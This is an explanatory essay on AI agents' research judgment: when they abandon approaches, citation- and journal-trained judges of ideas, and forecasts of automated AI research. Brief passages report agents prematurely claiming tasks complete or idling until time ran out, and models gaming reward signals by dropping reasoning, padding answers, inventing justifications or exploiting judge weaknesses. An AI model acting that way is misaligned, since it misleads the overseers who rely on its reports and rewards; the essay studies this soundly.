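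In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist in political economy. They found that the newest models design better studies but mostly fail to pick better questions. The models' questions might still have been nearly as good as the researcher's. But the same models beat the same researcher's study designs, so differences between fields or model generations cannot easily explain the gap. The separate-signal view predicts a gap like this, but the one-skill view is also consistent with it if the gap closes as time horizons grow.

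## Do models know when to abandon an approach?

An agent deciding whether to drop an approach has seen how the work is going, whereas a model choosing a problem has no results to go on. The decision also affects whether the agent finishes its task, so outcome rewards can teach it. If either choosing problems or knowing when to abandon an approach is part of being able to do long tasks, it should be knowing when to abandon an approach.

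### A worked example

Suppose an agent has 40 hours to solve a problem and two approaches it could try. Approach A has a 50% chance of being workable, and approach B, independently, has a 30% chance. The agent never succeeds with an unworkable approach, but with a workable one it succeeds at a rate of 0.1 per hour, so the chance of no success after t hours on it is e^(−0.1t).

The agent starts with A. If t hours pass without success, A may be unworkable, or the agent may have been unlucky. Bayes' rule gives the chance that A is workable after all:

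P(A workable | no success by t) = 0.5e^(−0.1t) / (0.5e^(−0.1t) + 0.5)

This equals B's 30% when e^(−0.1t) = 0.3 / 0.7, so t = 10 × ln(7/3) ≈ 8.5 hours. From then on, every failed hour on one approach makes the other look better, and the best plan is to keep alternating. Dividing the remaining 31.5 hours equally gives A 24.2 hours in total and B 15.8:

- Chance that A fails: 1 − 0.5 × (1 − e^(−2.42)) ≈ 0.544
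- Chance that B fails: 1 − 0.3 × (1 − e^(−1.58)) ≈ 0.762
- Chance that at least one succeeds: 1 − 0.544 × 0.762 ≈ 59%

Staying with A throughout gives 0.5 × (1 − e^(−4)) ≈ 49%. Other ways of dividing the time give these results:

| Hours on A | Hours on B | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 49% |
| 8.5 | 31.5 | 49% |
| 20 | 20 | 58% |
| 24.2 | 15.8 | 59% |
| 30 | 10 | 57% |

Switching permanently from A to B after 8.5 hours is no better than staying with A, because the two approaches are equally promising at that point and the remaining 31.5 hours are worth the same on either. The agent gains by giving both a fair trial, and how exactly it divides the time matters little.

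Developers can train this habit with an outcome reward. By the statistical standards used earlier for choosing projects, telling a 49% success rate from a 59% one takes about 430 runs of each kind, which could all run in parallel in under two days. However, an agent that spent 24.2 hours on A before trying B would have the same 59% success rate but take longer on average. A pass/fail reward therefore trains an agent to leave enough time for a second approach, but not to switch promptly unless the developer also penalizes time spent.

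### When do agents stop?

In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how agents use their time on two benchmarks. They analyzed 665 runs by seven models on AutoLab, which has 36 research and engineering tasks with budgets of 2 to 12 hours. They also analyzed 1,517 runs by nine models on FrontierSWE, which has 34 software tasks and a 20-hour limit. Both benchmarks score work along the way and keep the best result, so the team could calculate what many of the runs would have scored under different stopping rules.

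Agents usually stop early. They ended 66% of the AutoLab runs themselves, typically after using only a third of the budget, and 77% of the FrontierSWE runs finished before the deadline. They tended to stop just after submitting work, whether or not it had raised their score. In 87% of the AutoLab runs that agents ended, they finished by claiming the work was complete. But other runs by the same model on the same task that had similar scores and kept going gained a further 4.8 points out of 100 on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE. One plausible cause is training on tasks with a pass mark, where more work after a correct answer earns no further reward.

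These agents gave up on the whole task too soon, which is a different mistake from staying too long with one approach. Software that started a fresh run whenever the agent quit raised scores by 4.4 points on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE, mostly by using time the agent had left unused.

Restarting agents that had stopped improving did not help. When the software restarted any run that had gone a fifth of its budget without improving, as well as any run where the agent quit, scores were 4.6 points lower on AutoLab and 11.5 points lower on FrontierSWE than when it restarted only after the agent quit. As in the worked example, a long stretch without progress made another improvement less likely, though only slightly on AutoLab. But Zheng and colleagues found that it didn't predict the size of the next improvement, which depended on how far the run was behind the scores other runs had reached.

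This result is consistent with the example, where the agent lost nothing by leaving A and could return to it later. A restarted agent loses its files and everything it has learned about the problem. A stalled agent might also have changed its approach without restarting. The result is therefore good evidence against discarding a stalled run, but weak evidence about whether the agent should have tried something else within it.

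### Staying with the first idea

In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) ran agents repeatedly on 13 long research and engineering tasks. For some of the tasks, they had a language model judge which submissions took similar approaches. Most runs stayed close to an approach they had found early. On one programming problem, eight runs of the same agent settled on ideas from five different groups, and their final scores ranged from 68 to 100. Some agents used most of their compute refining an inferior idea, which fits Epoch AI's remark that models rely on their first attempts.

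The team then used software to choose which attempts to continue. It started each task with four copies of the agent and kept the one that scored highest. After a third of the budget, and again after two thirds, it made four new copies and kept the best. The new copies received all the files but none of the earlier conversation. With equal compute, the average score on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.47 for one uninterrupted run, 0.54 for the best of four shorter runs and 0.78 with the software's intervention.

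On the 11 tasks where Cai and colleagues tested each part separately, clearing the conversation raised the average from 0.45 to 0.55 without any extra copies. The model and files were the same, but the agent made more progress when it could not see its earlier reasoning. This suggests that the agents were able to find better approaches but stayed with worse ones. It also helps explain why discarding whole runs did so badly for Zheng and colleagues, since an agent can drop its line of thought without losing its work.

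*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) measured when a long session becomes less productive than starting again. If every fresh attempt is equally good on average, the best of n attempts beats the best of m others with probability n / (n + m), or odds of n to m. Elo, a rating system from chess, converts odds of 10 to 1 into a lead of 400 points. Fresh attempts therefore gain 400 points for each tenfold increase in compute, whatever the task.

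Across 14 tasks, some of the four agents tested improved faster than this at first, but all four were improving more slowly by the largest budgets, near 100 million tokens. On a packing puzzle, three separate sessions totaling 100 million tokens beat one long session by 264 points, enough to win about 82% of comparisons, and beat ten short sessions by 355 points, enough to win about 89%. As in the example, starting over too often was at least as bad as never starting over.

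Skilled people showed the opposite pattern. Liu and colleagues examined the top 50 contestants in seven programming contests lasting 10 to 14 days, and found that each doubling of their time brought a larger gain than the one before. In one of these contests, the ten best people eventually overtook agents that had run for up to three days. However, studying only top contestants makes people look better, since those whose late changes of approach failed were less likely to finish near the top. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the later progress came from changing approach.

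### Do agents lose track of time?

One suggested reason models fail long tasks is that they manage time poorly. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested agents' time management in *AgentTime* by telling them how long to work on 222 tasks, from about a minute to 60 hours. Separately, they asked each agent to predict how long it would need for a task and compared the prediction with the time it took when it had no limit.

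| Model | Typical miss on requested time | Increase in working time when asked for 16 times longer | Typical miss on its own forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.9-fold | 1.9-fold | 2.6-fold |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.8-fold | 5.0-fold | 3.8-fold |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.2-fold | 12.1-fold | 2.9-fold |

The forecasts were mostly too long. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) had earlier found that models overestimated how long agentic tasks would take by 5 to 10 times, so newer models may have improved, although the tasks were different. An agent that expects everything to take three times as long as it does may decide it has no time to try a second approach.

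However, a model that keeps better time does not necessarily use that time better. Astra followed time requests much more closely than the earlier Sol, but the researchers found it still doing real work near the end in only 11 of 49 punctual runs on agentic tasks. In 24 it was rechecking earlier work, and in 14 it had apparently finished and then slept until the time was up. For all three models, asking for much more time raised the score on only about a quarter of tasks.

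Misjudging time also doesn't explain most of the early stopping on AutoLab. Agents checked a clock in only 10% of runs, and when they ended a run themselves, only 3% of their final messages mentioned time. They stopped because they considered the work done. *InnovatorBench* (2025) describes an older agent that knew it had about 21 hours left but still made the bad decision to kill a 10-hour training run and look for a faster method.

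Agents seem to have more trouble judging whether their current work will succeed. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replayed unfinished runs to the five models that had produced them and asked at each step whether the model could still finish within its budget. In runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. They usually recognized failure only in the last fifth. In the worked example, this would be like still giving A good odds after 24 hours without success.

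The models' judgments before the end of a run were still somewhat useful. Stopping each run when the model first declared the task impossible within its budget would have cut token use in failed runs by 28% to 64%, depending on the model, and lowered success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Agents don't normally make this assessment at every step, so part of the weakness may be that they don't check. But most of these tasks were much shorter than a research project, and judging that a budget is too small is different from judging that another approach would work better.

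### Does switching improve as horizons grow?

No study has compared how well many models with known time horizons decide when to abandon an approach. The available comparisons suggest that newer models make some of the crudest mistakes less often. In the failures that Kwa and colleagues examined, o1 repeated actions that had already failed far less often than an early GPT-4 model did. Efficiency as measured by TasteVal has also risen steadily, which suggests that models make better decisions after each experiment, including about what to drop.

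METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compared two newer models on almost the same task that the agent with the training script was given. People had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the later Fable 5. With Fable 5, they needed about 4.4 hours to match the result reached in eight hours with Opus 4.6. Better decisions about when to switch approaches could have contributed, but so could better ideas, fewer bugs or more help from the people.

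Other results give less support to the one-skill view. Lin and colleagues found only a weak correlation, about 0.35, between how often models completed tasks and how well they judged whether they could. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks, where the agent should act on one task and refrain on the other. Models were 21 percentage points better at acting. No model got both tasks right in more than 60% of pairs, although the best newer models did much better than GPT-4o, at 33%. Refraining from an action is only loosely related to abandoning a failing approach, so this evidence is indirect.

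*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scored seven models separately on finding good directions and on responding to feedback in AutoLab's tasks. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied at 0.555 on finding directions but scored 0.858 and 0.920 on responding to feedback. LongCat-2.0 ranked sixth on directions and first on feedback. The two abilities can therefore vary independently across models. However, the feedback score measures how well an agent keeps its gains and recovers after making things worse, so an agent could score well while continuing to improve the wrong approach.

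Training on long tasks may also teach agents to persist more than it teaches them to switch approaches. *AutoLab* (2026) reports that the strongest predictor of success on its benchmark is whether an agent keeps testing and editing over many hours. Training on such tasks would make agents less likely to quit too early, and their time horizons would grow. It would help less with agents that stick to one group of ideas, because refining a mediocre idea also raises the score.

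*Revisiting bottlenecks in automated AI research*, a post by one AI researcher, treats "rabbit-holing" as a coding weakness that should disappear within the year, but doesn't extend that forecast to ideas and taste. The post thus treats knowing when to abandon an approach as part of being able to do long tasks, while leaving doubts about problem selection. The evidence fits this view of abandoning approaches when the dead end is obvious because the agent gets errors or no score. However, agents running GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 still needed outside help to leave approaches that worked passably.

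### When nothing signals failure

Software around the model can provide that help so well that the model's own decisions hardly matter. A developer who adds restarts and parallel copies could report a longer time horizon with the same model. On a checkable task, users may not care whether the model or the software made the decision. But most of this software relies on a score to choose which attempt to keep. When Zheng and colleagues returned the last attempt instead of the best-scoring one, restarting did about 8 points worse than leaving a single run alone. Their best stopping rule also needed other models' scores on the same task, which nobody has for a new research project. Clearing the conversation doesn't require choosing between attempts, so that method might still work there.

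Research also includes problems that have no solution. In the worked example, there is a 35% chance that neither approach can work. If a researcher divides 40 hours between the approaches in the best way and neither succeeds, that chance rises to 0.35 / 0.415, or about 84%. The researcher should then consider dropping the problem, but pass/fail rewards don't encourage this. If training includes only solvable tasks, the agent never encounters a case where dropping the problem would be right.

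In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) followed one agent for about ten weeks on a more open-ended project, in which it ran roughly 100 experiments to design an unusual kind of image-recognition model. Each experiment had an accuracy score, but no score could show that a whole line of work was exhausted. Most of the early gains came in the first 13 experiments. The agent then tried 29 more variations, six of which improved accuracy, by an average of 0.17 percentage points. It moved on only after people gave it access to published research and changed its instructions to allow deeper changes to the code, so the earlier instructions may have kept it from moving on sooner.

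The last phase is harder to blame on missing permissions, because the agent already had access to papers and code, and its instructions asked for bold ideas. After one success, it tried five small variations on the same design, all of which failed. The agent repeatedly wrote in its notes that it should pivot to "a fundamentally different operator family", but its next proposal was usually another small change.

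The project's rules encouraged this caution. After each experiment, the agent had to discard any change that did not beat the best design so far. A new approach that needed three or four experiments to catch up would have been discarded after the first. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of the agent's preference for small steps to this rule, and the rest to its caution after bold attempts failed and its reliance on familiar papers. They studied only one agent on one project, so they could not test how much bolder it would have been under different rules.

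## Can judgment be trained directly?

When a project gives an agent no sign that it has picked the wrong direction, a developer can look for a training signal in how earlier research turned out. Several groups have trained models on labels made from records such as citation counts, journal decisions and benchmark results. Their work concerns choosing what to do rather than when to stop, because public records contain little about the projects researchers dropped.

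### Training a judge on citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, started with 2.1 million preprints published through 2024. They paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date, and labeled the more-cited paper as the better one. They kept a pair only if the less-cited paper had at least 30% fewer citations than the other, and at least eight fewer. This left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

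A language model then learned, through reinforcement learning, to predict the labels. It read both titles and abstracts, wrote out its reasoning and picked a paper, and it earned a reward for each correct pick. Developers train models on code in much the same way, except that here the answer is checked against the citation record instead of by a program. The choice takes judgment, but it can be checked immediately because the papers have already had years to collect citations.

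Training made Qwen3-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, much better at picking the right paper from a pair. The model saw each pair in both orders and received credit only if it picked the right paper both times, so random guessing would score 25%.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Papers from the training period | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
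| Physics, after training on computer science only | 64.4% | 70.9% |
| Mathematics, after training on computer science only | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Biology preprints | 65.0% | 70.6% |

A judge could do well by guessing which abstracts came from famous laboratories. To check for this, Tong and colleagues collected 541 pairs in which both papers had a link to the same computer science professor and came from the same subfield and quarter. They also built 245 pairs with closely matched topics. Training still raised accuracy on these pairs by 8 to 12 percentage points, so the fame of authors or institutions cannot explain most of the gain. The popularity of a method still could, because popular methods attract citations whoever writes about them. In one correct prediction, the judge's written reasoning listed "citation momentum" as a consideration.

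### Training on publication decisions

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, used journals' decisions rather than citations because, they argue, citations arrive years after anyone has to decide whether an idea is worth pursuing. In each of eight social sciences, experts sorted journals into four tiers: exceptional, strong, fair and limited. A language model condensed each article into a pitch of 120 to 150 words, leaving out the results, authors and journal. Other models then learned to predict the tier from the pitch, using between 2,094 and 5,593 examples per field.

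These models were trained by direct fine-tuning, which shows a model the correct label for each example and makes that label more probable. The model writes no reasoning. On articles published after June 2025, the best model in each field chose the right tier with an accuracy that ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had no such training, averaged 34% and 31%.

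In management research, Gong and colleagues also recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members:

| Who chose the tier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| Eleven leading models without this training, on average | 31.1% |
| Individual editors and board members, on average | 36.2% |
| Model trained by reinforcement learning with written reasoning | 40.3% |
| Majority vote of editors and board members | 41.6% |
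| Four models trained by direct fine-tuning | 55.0% to 59.2% |

The comparison with editors is less impressive than it looks, because editors normally read a whole manuscript and had not seen thousands of labeled pitches. Each pitch received only about three expert ratings, and the majority vote covers only the 89 of 120 pitches without a tie. Editors also don't have to infer a journal's tier from a summary as part of their job, and this is the task the fine-tuned models do better.

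Direct fine-tuning also beat reinforcement learning, by roughly 15 to 19 points. The reinforcement learning setup rewarded a model for reasoning to the right tier, with partial credit for a neighboring tier and none if its reasoning supported a different answer from the one it gave. Gong and colleagues suggest that this kind of judgment is tacit, so putting it into words makes it worse. Extra reasoning didn't help GPT-5.5 on these tasks either. But the gap may also reflect how much information a model gets per example, since direct fine-tuning supplies the right answer while reinforcement learning mostly scores the model's own guesses. The result comes from one setup in one field, and Fable 5 improved with more effort on TASTE, which suggests that reasoning can help with other judgments about research.

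### Did the models learn journals' habits?

These models may have learned only the quirks of citations and journals from training. In the publication study, the lowest tier of psychology journals includes *Psychology of Religion and Spirituality* and the *Journal of Reproductive and Infant Psychology*. A model could put every pitch about religion or pregnancy in that tier, regardless of the idea's quality.

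The economics results fit this suspicion. The "fair" tier includes specialist journals on economic history, health economics and population economics. When the best model placed a pitch there, it was right 97% of the time. The top tier consists of five general journals, and the model was right only 64% of the time when it placed a pitch there.

Gong and colleagues reply that surface cues can't be enough, because models without this training have probably learned the journal hierarchy too, yet perform close to chance. However, those models haven't learned which journals the experts put in each tier, and a few thousand examples could teach them that. When Gong and colleagues shortened the pitches to two or three sentences, accuracy fell only from 55.0% to 49.2% for a fine-tuned GPT-4.1, but from 57.5% to 33.3% for a smaller model. The larger model did not depend on details of wording, although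 the shortened pitches still revealed the topic.

Models trained only on management averaged 32% to 38% in the other seven fields, little better than models with no training on journals. Most of what they learned was specific to management or its journals.

Tong and colleagues' citation-trained judge also did worse when another team tested it. *IdeaReward* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) rewrote papers as anonymous research proposals and compared 23 ways of evaluating them. The judge scored 60.6% at picking the more-cited idea, where guessing would give 50%. This was the best result of the 23, but GPT-5.5 was close behind at 58.8%. On ideas from accepted and rejected conference papers, the judge scored 51.6%.

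Tong and colleagues reported 88.5% accuracy at predicting conference reviewers' ratings. But their test compared papers from the top tenth of ratings with papers from the bottom tenth, while Xin and colleagues included much closer cases. The judge had also trained on titles and abstracts, so it may have been less accurate on the longer proposals. It probably learned to tell very strong papers from very weak ones, which is useful but much easier than choosing between two reasonable projects.

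Combining several kinds of label works better. Xin and colleagues trained a judge on 19,670 pairs, using peer reviews, citations and artificial examples such as deliberately weakened proposals. It reached 67.8% on conference decisions and 72.4% on citations, compared with 62.8% and 60.6% for the best of the other evaluators. In a sample of 200 comparisons, people chose the same best idea as the labels 84.5% of the time. Together with the gains on later papers and across fields, this is fair evidence that some of what the models learn is about the ideas themselves, though it doesn't show how much.

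### Separate but cheap to train

These results suggest a position between the two views: research judgment needs its own training signal, but training on it costs little. Gong and colleagues trained 24 models, three in each field, for about $80 in fees and 72 hours of GPU time. If so little training adds a lot, earlier training must have left the ability undeveloped or unused. This favors the view that judgment needs a separate signal, but it also means judgment might lag only until a developer collects suitable labels.

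Two findings fit the view that research judgment is part of being able to do long tasks. On the first test in Tong and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% with no special training, almost the same as the trained Qwen3-30B. General training had already given GPT-5.4 most of the ability that Qwen gained from citation labels. In one family of models without the special training, scores also rose from 50% to 64% as size increased from 7 billion to 32 billion parameters.

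Much of the gain on publication decisions also seems to come from learning to use the rating scale properly. Six of the 11 untrained models never put a management pitch in the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in a single tier. A model that rates nearly everything "strong" will score near chance even if it can rank the ideas correctly.

Asking models to compare two pitches removes this problem. GPT-5.2 chose the pitch from the higher-tier journal 78.7% of the time with no special training. Fine-tuning raised GPT-4.1's score from 76.0% to 84.3%, a gain of about 8 points, while the smaller models gained more than 30 points when they had to name the tier. The 8-point gain is more relevant to problem selection, because a researcher with ten possible projects mainly needs to know which is best.

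The labels also go out of date. Gong and colleagues trained one model on management articles from 2015 to 2020 and tested it on articles from after June 2025. It scored 46.7%, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on recent articles. Guessing would score 25%, so the model trained on older articles kept about two thirds of the advantage over guessing after roughly five years, a loss of about 8% a year. The older training set was also smaller, so aging may account for only part of the loss. AI research probably changes faster than management research, but taste that lost value this slowly would take little work to keep up to date.

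The intermediate position is much less certain for decisions to abandon a project. There is no public collection of 700,000 dropped projects that records which ones would have succeeded. A developer could create labels from its own saved runs by continuing some copies and switching others to a different approach, but each label would require new compute. Training on published papers, which takes little compute, could therefore improve problem selection first, even though ordinary outcome rewards are better suited to teaching abandonment decisions.

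### What happens when a model optimizes against a judge?

A judge is most useful to a developer as a source of rewards for another model. Tong and colleagues gave a second model the title and abstract of a recent, highly cited paper and had it write eight ideas for follow-up work. The judge compared every pair of ideas, and each idea's reward was the share of the other seven that it beat. After training on 4,000 papers, the model had learned to write ideas that the judge preferred.

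After training, the 30-billion-parameter version's ideas beat its earlier ones in 81.5% of comparisons, or 83.0% when the starting papers were newer than those used in training. But three other language models picked the winners by predicting which idea would get more citations, and nobody carried out the ideas.

Tong and colleagues got much of the same improvement when they took rewards from a model with no citation training. The win rates were 73.0% and 70.5%, where 50% would mean no improvement. Most of the gain therefore came from learning to get high ratings from a language model, and citation training added about 9 to 13 percentage points.

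A simple calculation shows why pleasing a judge is different from improving an idea. Suppose that an idea's quality and the judge's score both follow bell curves, with correlation ρ between them. The judge then ranks two random ideas correctly with probability

½ + arcsin(ρ) / π

An accuracy of 67.8%, the figure for Xin and colleagues' judge on conference decisions, corresponds to a ρ of about 0.53. If a laboratory generates many proposals and takes the one with the highest score, the winner's expected quality is only 0.53 times its score:

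| Proposals generated | Winner's score | Winner's actual quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.7 |

The figures are standard deviations above the average proposal. Selection still helps, but almost half of the apparent improvement comes from the judge's error. The true correlation is probably lower than 0.53, because Xin and colleagues left out pairs with nearly equal ratings. "Quality" here means only what conference reviewers would think of a proposal.

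Xin and colleagues tried this kind of selection on 60 topics, with seven proposals for each. When their trained judge and GPT-5.5 chose different proposals and two experts had a preference, the experts favored the trained judge's choice 63% of the time. This result is consistent with a modest benefit but was not statistically significant.

Training against a judge is riskier than using it to select among proposals. Selection is affected only by the judge's mistakes about proposals that already exist, while training can push a model toward text unlike anything in the labeled data. If the judge slightly overrates broad claims, the model will learn to make broader ones, and its score will keep rising after the ideas stop improving. Developers can collect new labels on the model's latest proposals and retrain the judge, but the additional expert judgments make the training signal more expensive.

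Existing judges have weaknesses that a model could exploit during such training. In 50 pairs that each matched a human-written idea with a model-written one, the citation-trained judge agreed with two experts only 20% of the time. Agreement this far below the 50% expected by chance suggests that the judge preferred something the experts disliked, probably the way models write. Xin and colleagues also gave four AI evaluators 50 ideas from published papers. Depending on the evaluator, they rated between 42% and 100% of them as novel. A model could earn high rewards from these evaluators by proposing work that somebody had already done.

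The citation data is also weak on feasibility, because every abstract in it describes a project that somebody finished. It gives a judge no examples of ideas that failed, and a proposal for an impossible experiment may read just like the abstract of a successful one.

### Training on results

Developers can avoid some of these problems by labeling ideas with experimental results. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 pairs of ideas, each labeled with the idea that had performed better on a set of benchmarks. With a tool for finding relevant papers, the model reached 63.6% accuracy on unpublished projects from a study of AI-generated ideas. This is closer to a test of research than a comparison of proposals is, because the predictions were checked against real results. But it doesn't show how much a laboratory's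 research would improve if the model chose its projects.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained a model much smaller than GPT-5 on results from language-processing benchmarks. After direct fine-tuning, it picked the better of two ideas 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, where a correct answer meant picking the same idea in both presentation orders. On benchmarks from other fields, it had no advantage, scoring 45.7% to GPT-5's 46.0%.

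Reinforcement learning with written reasoning scored lower than direct fine-tuning on language processing, at 71.4%, but higher on the other fields, at 49.1%. It also scored 4 points higher on the separate test set built for the earlier study. Direct fine-tuning may therefore do better on familiar material partly because it learns patterns that don't carry over to other material, which would also explain some of its advantage in the publication study.

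Rewarding correct predictions did not guarantee sound reasoning. In one run, the model stopped writing any reasoning but still received the format reward. When Mule and colleagues penalized short answers, the model repeated the same three or four sentences before giving its prediction. Another version began to justify its choices by calling an idea "more recent", though the descriptions contained no dates.

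Results are a better label than popularity, but they cover less of research judgment. Both studies fix the goal in advance, and the task is to predict which method will score higher, much as the laboratory might predict whether new data loading or new arithmetic would speed up its script more. The labels don't show whether the benchmark was worth improving, so developers still have to rely on citations, reviews and other people's opinions to judge that.

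In 2026 work described by Trehan and Chopra, Si and colleagues ran experiments on GPUs and used the results to improve ideas written by language models. Replacing the learned judge with experiments removes the reward for ideas that merely sound good. But it again requires running each idea, so it is practical mainly for ideas that a laboratory can test quickly.

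## What follows for forecasts and for automated alignment research if judgment lags?

Anyone forecasting when AI systems will do AI research on their own must assume how fast research judgment improves. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025) treats coding and research taste as different skills and expresses this assumption as a number that readers can change.

### How a forecast separates coding from taste

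The model uses METR's time horizon to forecast when the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff, will arrive. The forecasters extend the trend in that horizon and guess how long a horizon such a system would need. They then convert the required horizon into effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency.

Research taste determines how long it takes to get from there to a Superhuman AI Researcher, which would match the best human researcher's taste and make human researchers unnecessary. In the model, taste is the value gained from each experiment:

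research effort = taste × experiment throughput

Throughput depends on coding labor and on compute for experiments. Once coding is fast, additional coding labor helps less and less because experiments have to wait for compute. Better taste still helps because it makes each experiment yield more.

Taste follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The median human researcher has a taste of 1, and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, has 3.7. Each standard deviation therefore multiplies the value of an experiment by 3.7^(1/3.1), or about 1.53. AI systems have some level of taste when they automate coding, and gain about three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace.

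These numbers rest on little data. AI Futures Project acknowledges that many of the model's parameters are intuitive guesses. It estimated the rate of improvement from how quickly AI systems had passed through the human range on a variety of measures, so it assumes that taste will improve as quickly as those abilities did. Its evidence for the shape of the curve is a survey of 12 people. Their answers implied that a standard deviation is worth about as much near the top of the range as across the whole upper half, but the modelers advise taking this with "a huge grain of salt".

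There is no human data for taste far above the human range. Kwa asked whether a system nine standard deviations above the median would find ideas 50 times better, as the formula implies. The model does eventually limit taste. It also averages taste across a company's researchers, although the few who set the company's direction may have an influence far out of proportion to their number.

The model gives taste its own parameters, but taste still rises with effective compute regardless of what the developer trains on. This makes the model closer to the one-skill view than the separate parameters imply. Kwa suggests that coding and taste lie on one spectrum, which would remove the division between them.

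### How the forecasts changed in 2026

In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was 2031. By April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had moved his date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The reasons all concerned coding. METR's time-horizon trend was faster than previously assumed, and Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one. With a four-month doubling time, that cut alone brings the date forward by about six months.

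*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) then added two other ways to forecast when coding will be fully automated, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. It treated time horizon as a weak basis for the forecast because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

Leaving research taste out of a forecast doesn't necessarily make the forecast earlier. Kwa's simpler model for METR ignores the possibility that taste develops late, but it still predicts 99% automation of AI research in around 2032. Kwa found the AI Futures Model's conclusions fairly robust to such simplifications.

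### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The biggest revision came in November, after METR published its assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, examining internal performance data, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025. It tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

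The doubling is uncertain. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 with other companies' models included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so Anthropic's models could have improved twice as fast on such tasks without improving as quickly at choosing what to research.

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence behind them, saying that the evidence could help other developers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that the redactions include METR's reasons for thinking AI now causes most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too, according to Mowshowitz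 (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A shortage of research judgment would presumably have appeared in that analysis.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold. Cotra believes Anthropic has also crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires the speed of progress to double for reasons that plausibly include AI doing the research. That threshold concerns speed, so a company could cross it with agents that still choose projects badly.

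In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) treats the assessment as strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating by itself. For that to happen, better models must supply more research labor, the labor must produce more research, and the research must produce better models. Davidson now thinks better models add much more labor than he had assumed. He is also somewhat more confident that labor produces research, because progress roughly doubled in speed without compute limiting it. Compute could still become a bottleneck later.

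When Davidson adjusts labor for quality, he counts both better judgment and faster execution. He therefore can't tell from the assessment how much of the extra labor came from better judgment. The pace could have doubled because agents wrote code much faster or because they chose better experiments.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, suggests that more compute for experiments is another likely cause of the acceleration. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out. If Tadepalli is right, part of the acceleration came from running more experiments, so it is weaker evidence of better judgment.

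Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, reacted more strongly. They calculated from METR's estimates that AI was making progress 1.7 times faster. In their most aggressive August forecast, the chance of that much acceleration by November was less than 4%. When they kept only the simulations that matched this acceleration, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. In the median case, AI systems had already matched the median researcher's taste in September 2026.

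That level of taste was inferred from the speed of progress, not measured. Public models still fell short on Epoch AI's research tasks, although Anthropic's unreleased models may be better. If more experiments or faster coding produced more of the acceleration than the forecast assumes, its starting estimate of taste is too high.

### How much does slower taste delay the forecast?

A rough calculation shows how strongly the date depends on the rate at which taste improves. Suppose AI systems did match the median researcher in September 2026, and a Superhuman AI Researcher needs the taste of someone at the 99.9th percentile. Progress continues at twice the 2025 pace, without accelerating further. If taste improves by r standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, the remaining time in years is

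3.1 / (2r)

| Improvement in taste (r) | Time needed | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 3, as in the model | 6 months | March 2027 |
| 1.5 | 12 months | September 2027 |
| 1 | 19 months | April 2028 |
| 0.5 | 37 months | October 2029 |

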